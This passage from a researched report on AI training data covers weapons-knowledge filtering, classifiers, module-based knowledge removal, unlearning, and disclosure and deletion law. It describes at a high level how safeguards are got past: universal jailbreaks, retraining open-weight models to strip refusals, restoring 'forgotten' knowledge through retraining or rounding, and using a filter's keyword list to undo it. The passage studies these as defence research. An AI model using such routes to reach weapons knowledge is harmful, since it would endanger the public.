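But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities changed fairly little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve these results, but that Anthropic would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. He was not convinced that the lower risk would justify the loss to science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research, since a model that can look something up does not need to have learned it in training. Anthropic had tried filtering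 that took this into account, but the result did not reassure it enough.

Wei limited his conclusion to these weapons. He thought filtering might still make sense for subjects with little legitimate use, or for papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

Anthropic prefers Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden question, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusal rates by only 0.38%, but the evidence that it was similarly robust came from synthetic tests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

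A classifier is easier to correct than the model it is used with. When Anthropic wanted its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 to block fewer harmless requests, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. A developer that had filtered too much biology out of its training data would have to retrain the model itself.

However, classifiers provide no protection while they are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for these chats for eleven months. A model trained on data filtered to remove bioweapons knowledge would have lacked that knowledge the whole time.

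### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien, speaking only for himself, welcomed Wei's account but pointed out that it came without data. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter, or whether it had replaced the text it removed. They also could not tell how much knowledge of related science the models lost, or whether Anthropic had tested them with exam questions or realistic tasks. Some of the conclusions might have been extrapolated from simpler experiments.

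O'Brien reported that, in his own project, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

He accepted that it was debatable whether the benefits of filtering outweighed the drawbacks for closed models such as Claude, which have other safeguards. An open-weight model has no conversation monitor unless the person running it installs one, and retraining can remove its refusals.

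### Which claims have evidence behind them

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Wei: narrow filtering has small effects | Unpublished experiments |
| Wei: effective filtering would cost too much science | Partly unpublished experiments, partly prediction |
| Wei: search tools will make filtering less useful | Prediction, with some support from published experiments |
| Wei: classifiers protect well against misuse | Published experiments by Anthropic |
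| O'Brien: a careful filter loses little | Published experiments on fairly small models |
| O'Brien: open-weight models need more than refusal training | Published experiments by several groups |

Anthropic's private results do not necessarily contradict its published ones. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing. The experiment was a success, but a company trying to make a model useless to a weapons maker could reasonably consider that reduction small.

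The two sides have different subjects in mind when they discuss the loss to science. O'Brien and colleagues used a test of harmless biology that left out virology and medical genetics, the kinds of subject that Wei wants Claude to know. A filter could therefore do well on that test and still be unacceptable to Anthropic. The most useful missing figure is how much legitimate virology a large model can still do after filtering, compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Anthropic is better placed than most to measure this.

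In published results so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this with language models, and Maiwald and colleagues found it with protein models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the trend to language models with 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. These results point against the view of some people who agree with Wei, who suspect that a more capable model can work out the missing facts from what it does know.

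Extending this trend to the largest commercial models would be risky. The experiments mostly measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of whether a model could reason its way to a missing step. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also worry that larger models learn more from the few documents a filter misses, so in *Beyond Data Filtering* they look for methods that tolerate labelling errors.

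Wei's argument about search tools has become stronger. O'Brien's team had played down the danger of models looking things up because a person could find the same text. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of the time. AI agents now help him enormously, even with programming he knows how to do, so a person's ability to find a paper no longer means that a model adds little. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies will treat it as a complete solution.

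A model without virology knowledge might have to read millions of tokens to look up what it lacks, according to a comment in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work. That could slow an attacker down, but this reading will cost less as models become cheaper to run.

### Claude and the weapons thresholds

Little is public about filtering in Claude models. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text from the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for stricter protections, known as ASL-3, but could not establish that the model was below it. That fits Anthropic's 2025 announcement that it was applying the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the filtering made without an unfiltered Opus 4 for comparison.

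Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

It is getting harder to rule out that models have crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but described the decision as much less clear than earlier ones and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for the threshold would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

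Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards around models that may already have dangerous knowledge, and also uses these safeguards to give different users different access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An attacker who got past them would reach the same knowledge that Mythos has.

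### A lead of about three months

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That would make it roughly level with the closed models of early September, when Anthropic already treated its own models as able to help with known weapons. But general benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons knowledge, and the gap varies by subject. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

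If the gap in biology is similar, any safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value within months, once people can download a comparable model. This weakens the case for broad filtering at Anthropic, whose customers would lose useful science in exchange for fairly brief protection. Classifiers have the same limit, but customers lose less useful science with them, and Anthropic can adjust them for each new model.

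The short gap also makes filtering more important for companies like Moonshot, which cannot rely on a monitor instead, as Anthropic can. Moonshot has reported filtering data to limit hacking ability, but O'Brien considers the results on its private tests weak. Retraining can undo even a thorough filter, but an open-weight developer's alternative is often a safeguard that fails even sooner.

### A second model for vetted scientists

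O'Brien proposed a compromise for closed models. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data and makes a copy after midtraining. The original goes through ordinary post-training and serves more than 99% of users. The developer trains the copy further on the removed documents and other sensitive material, and gives access only to registered users, such as biologists. O'Brien guessed that the original might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student.

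The developer pays for the expensive part of training only once. It could publish the general model's parameters and keep the specialist model on its own servers, although it would then have to protect the specialist model's parameters from theft.

Roland and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with models of 800 million parameters. They trained a base model without four specialist subjects, then trained a separate copy on each subject, mixed with some general text. Each copy did about as well on its subject as models that had seen that subject throughout pretraining. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens, so the result may not apply to a science as large as virology. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that learning a subject late can be less effective than learning it during pretraining.

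### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach trains one model on everything but stores each dangerous subject in parameters that the developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few of the model's internal units for the subject. Training then works differently for three kinds of text:

- When a document clearly belongs to the dangerous subject, only the reserved units learn from it.
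- When a document is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved units off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the label is uncertain, the whole model learns as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero. The method works well even when a classifier misses some documents, because once the reserved units have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. In one test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved units, the model retained only about as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

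In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with only 13 million after a standard unlearning method. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the 92 million, but the new method kept more of those neighbouring subjects. However, it made general learning about 5% to 6% less efficient, which would be a large expense for a leading commercial model.

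Roland and colleagues developed the idea into GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a separate removable module for each subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Training separate filtered models to match just five of these versions would take five times as much computing.

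They trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM performed much like filtering at every size. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. Without the relevant modules, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter had not removed the unlabelled documents. Even at 60%, the model was far from ignorant of the removed subjects, although part of that result reflects general skill with language.

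The researchers tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover more knowledge. They also do not know whether post-training would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls ordinary filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives a model one fixed set of abilities. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude product and is not sure it ever will. GRAM also does not answer Wei's main objection, because some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate them.

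### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

DETER, the suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, runs a small part of the training in reverse. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus and trained on the rest. At regular intervals, they also took a training step that lowered the probability of the actual next token in the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

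The method worked better in larger models. At 113 million parameters, undoing it took three times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, and at 1.03 billion it took 20 times as much. Applying a standard unlearning method to the largest filtered model after pretraining raised the amount only about 1.5 times.

Most of the damage was to medicine, with some to biology and little to general knowledge. This pattern depended on how the training program kept its running record of recent adjustments, which influences each new adjustment. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the damage to biology was far greater, and most of the extra damage to medicine disappeared within a few steps of retraining.

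But even for the largest model, undoing DETER takes only about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP (6 × 1.03 billion parameters × 2.09 million tokens), which one modern AI processor can do in under a minute. DETER would have to become much more effective in larger models to stop anyone who already had the text. It also doesn't produce a version for vetted scientists, so a company would need to combine it with a second model.

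### What filtering adds in each case

In the table below, "broad" science use means that customers need subjects close to the dangerous one, such as virology. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control tool use, because anyone can connect the model to a search engine. For open-weight models, the tool-use column therefore describes what a likely attacker could set up.

| Weights | Tools | Science use | What filtering adds |
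|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | Narrow | A lot: it hinders people who cannot retrain a model, at little cost to other users |
| Open | None | Broad | A fair amount if the filter is narrow, though scientists may need a separate closed model |
| Open | Search | Narrow | Some: the model must first find and read the missing material, but no monitor will stop it |
| Open | Search | Broad | Little: the model knows the surrounding science and can look up much of the rest |
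| Closed | None | Narrow | A cheap second defence if classifiers fail or somebody steals the parameters |
| Closed | None | Broad | Useful protection for the public version, if vetted scientists get a second model or extra modules |
| Closed | Search | Narrow | A modest backup to monitoring the model's searches and answers |
| Closed | Search | Broad | The least: a narrow filter does little and a broad one removes science that customers need |

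## Keeping records, disclosing data and correcting a trained model

Nobody can work out from a finished model exactly what its developer collected, checked or filtered. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's records, and so does the developer if it later discovers that it trained on unlawful or dangerous data.

### What to record

A good record lets someone who was not involved check and repeat each decision. The invented example below covers a single source, and a real corpus would need a record for every source.

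| Item | Entry | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2.4 million life-science papers from a public repository | Everyone |
| Licence | Open licence on 2.31 million; the other 90,000 left out | Everyone |
| Date | Downloaded 3–9 February 2026, with a copy of the site's robots.txt | Everyone |
| Sampling result | 52 of 4,000 papers unacceptable (1.3%), mostly garbled scans | Everyone |
| Filter version | Weapons filter 2.3, with its keyword list and training examples | Auditors |
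| Threshold | 0.62, after trials at 0.40 and 0.80 | Auditors |
| Reason for threshold | At 0.40, small models lost four more points in virology and hardly any more weapons knowledge | Everyone, without the numbers |
| Share removed | 115,500 papers (5%) | Everyone |
| Precision | 190 of 500 removed papers were on target (38%) | Everyone |
| Recall | The filter caught 276 of 300 known target papers (92%) | Everyone |
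| Test results | Proxy test: 43% unfiltered, 33% filtered. General biology: 61% and 60% | Everyone |
| Used in | Midtraining of models A and B | Everyone |

The error rates let an outsider estimate how much the filter missed. It removed about 43,900 target papers (38% of 115,500). If that was 92% of the total, then about 3,800 are still in the corpus:

43,900 × 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 3,800

With only 300 known papers to test on, the true number could plausibly be between 2,300 and 5,400. It could be higher still if the test papers were easier to recognise than the rest.

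The last row shows which models are affected if the source turns out to be a problem. The developer should also keep a fingerprint of each document, so that it can recognise a deleted one if another supplier offers it.

EU law already requires some of this. The European Commission offers a Model Documentation Form as part of the Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act* describes the form as mainly a tool for regulators. The public gets a separate, much shorter document.

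### The EU's public summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, but not documents that a model only looks up while answering. The level of detail depends on the source:

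| Data | What the developer must publish | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data | Sellers, titles and prices |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
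| Its own web crawls | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Amounts |

Small companies need to list only 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. Developers must update the summary every six months if they keep training the model on new data, or sooner after a major change.

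The disclosed sizes are very approximate. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, the middle one covering 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for choosing these ranges over the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

The list of domains also has a large gap, because it covers only crawls by the developer or on its behalf. A developer that gets its web text from Common Crawl names Common Crawl and doesn't have to list any domains. A newspaper could then search the summary for its address and find nothing, even though the model was trained on its articles. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

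Developers must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. This duty doesn't cover legal text such as published virology papers, so a developer can complete the form without revealing whether it filters text about weapons.

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check individual works. Kieran Maynard, who writes a personal blog, points out that the answers are unaudited, so no one outside the company confirms a "no" answer about crawled data or user data.

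### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to more developers but requires less detail. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 has had to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, a requirement that could cover filtering out weapons information.

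The law exempts a few systems for security, aviation and national defence. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, and fine-tuning somebody else's model can trigger the duty.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the state would probably enforce it under the Unfair Competition Law, and California's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

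OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It describes data cleaning as "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic's disclosure is longer, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither company identified specific datasets. Anthropic did name Common Crawl in its EU summary, so the EU's more specific template seems to produce somewhat better answers.

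### How well developers comply

Large developers were slow to publish EU summaries of their training content. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

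All six of those companies have since published summaries for at least some models. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the same research project, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Those 46 include 14 from Google. They also include OpenAI's gpt-oss, although its model card gives more detail on weapons filtering than most summaries are required to give.

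The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the method also deducts points for empty optional fields. A high grade does not mean that the data is good. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose. Still, most of the best summaries come from small developers and public projects, which shows that the template is not too hard to complete.

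The lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty. It mentions possible fines but does not report that the Office has imposed any.

### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company makes three arguments: that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment; that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property; and that the law is too vague.

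In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the main constitutional questions will remain open unless the judges address them.

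Much depends on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California prefers a more lenient test for factual statements about products, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech win for xAI could endanger the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require. Lawyers on California's side think that is unlikely. A win based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less.

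### Why developers want secrecy

Developers' main argument against disclosure is commercial secrecy. Goodwin compares the choice and cleaning of data to a "secret recipe", which rivals could copy if they knew the ingredients. xAI adds that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. This argument is plausible for an unusual dataset that a company found or paid for, but much less so for Common Crawl, which is well known. California's lawyers reply that xAI has not identified any specific secret that it would have to publish.

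Security is a better reason for withholding some details of a weapons filter. Someone could use its keyword list to collect the missing text and undo the filter's effect. An attacker with the classifier and its threshold could test whether a planted document would get through. The share of documents removed, the error rates and the test results reveal much less, so security hardly justifies disclosing nothing. Developers can show the sensitive parts to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

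Other critics think the disclosure laws require the wrong information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a full list of contents would not show why a developer included something or how anybody could contest it. For example, the public doesn't know how the big companies' crawlers prioritise pages, although research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Developers build datasets by trial and error, he writes, but later describe the process as a tidy series of inevitable steps. He calls the current disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

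Orr is right that a list of sources reveals little about a developer's judgement. In the sample record, the choice of threshold affects how much virology the model learns, yet neither law clearly requires the developer to disclose that choice. Developers could meet part of his objection by recording their reasons and the alternatives they rejected on the day of each decision. But the list of sources matters more to an author who only wants to know whether a company used her book.

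### Correcting a model after training

A developer that finds unlawful or dangerous data in its corpus can easily delete the files. It also has several ways to deal with a model trained on the data, but none of them affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

| Remedy | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the beginning | Millions of dollars for Olmo 3, hundreds of millions for a leading commercial model | The highest, if the developer finds every copy of the data |
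| Retrain from a saved earlier version | Often a small fraction of that | The same, if the data entered only later |
| Unlearning | Low | Poor against anyone who can retrain the model |
| Output filter | Low, but continuing | Moderate, and the knowledge stays in the model |
| Withdrawal | The lost product | Complete for a model that only the company runs |

Good records can greatly reduce how much training a developer must repeat to remove bad data. If the bad data entered Olmo 3 only at midtraining, the Allen Institute could return to the version it saved at the end of pretraining. It would repeat at most 200 billion of about 6.1 trillion training tokens, or 3%, along with the post-training. If nobody knew when the data had entered, the only safe choice would be to retrain from the beginning.

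Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining altogether. The developer prepares one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to keep. In a simple version, the program adjusts the model to minimise

loss on the text to keep − λ × loss on the text to forget

where "loss" measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets how hard the program pushes. The model gets worse at the first kind of text while practising the second. If λ is too high, its other abilities suffer, and if it is too low, it forgets little. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity, as circuit breaking does.

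Models often retain knowledge after unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. They could not have learned these from the retraining text, so they must have retained them after unlearning.

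Knowledge that a model was meant to forget can return even without an attack. Many people round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this rounding in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after rounding. These methods change the parameters so little that rounding can cancel the change.

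A more robust approach is to apply unlearning first, then train a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the result. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that on simple language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. However, the method used 60% to 80% as much computing as retraining, which removed most of the saving in computing that unlearning offers.

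The right remedy depends on the problem. An output filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but if the Munich court is right that the parameters contain a copy, the infringement continues. If a model with weapons knowledge runs on the company's own servers, monitoring may be enough until a replacement is ready. Large developers release new models every few months, so they can often block the output at once and leave the data out of the next training run. That may not satisfy someone whose medical records remain in the current model.

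### Orders to delete models

Regulators sometimes demand more than the deletion of data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models as well:

- In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.
- In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
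- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete customers' images and any models built from them, after its software had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

These orders deprive a company of what it gained from the data, so it cannot benefit by breaking the law and deleting the files later. But none of them involved a large language model. Destroying one because of a tiny fraction of its data would be a much harsher penalty, and judges might well consider it disproportionate. The EDPB's 2024 opinion says that European privacy regulators can order a developer to erase a model if doing so is proportionate. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its work.

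The Anthropic book settlement was much milder. Anthropic had to pay for the books and destroy the files it had downloaded from two shadow libraries, along with any copies, once it was no longer legally required to preserve them as evidence. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model, so if a pirated book had helped to train Claude, the model kept whatever it had learned from that book.
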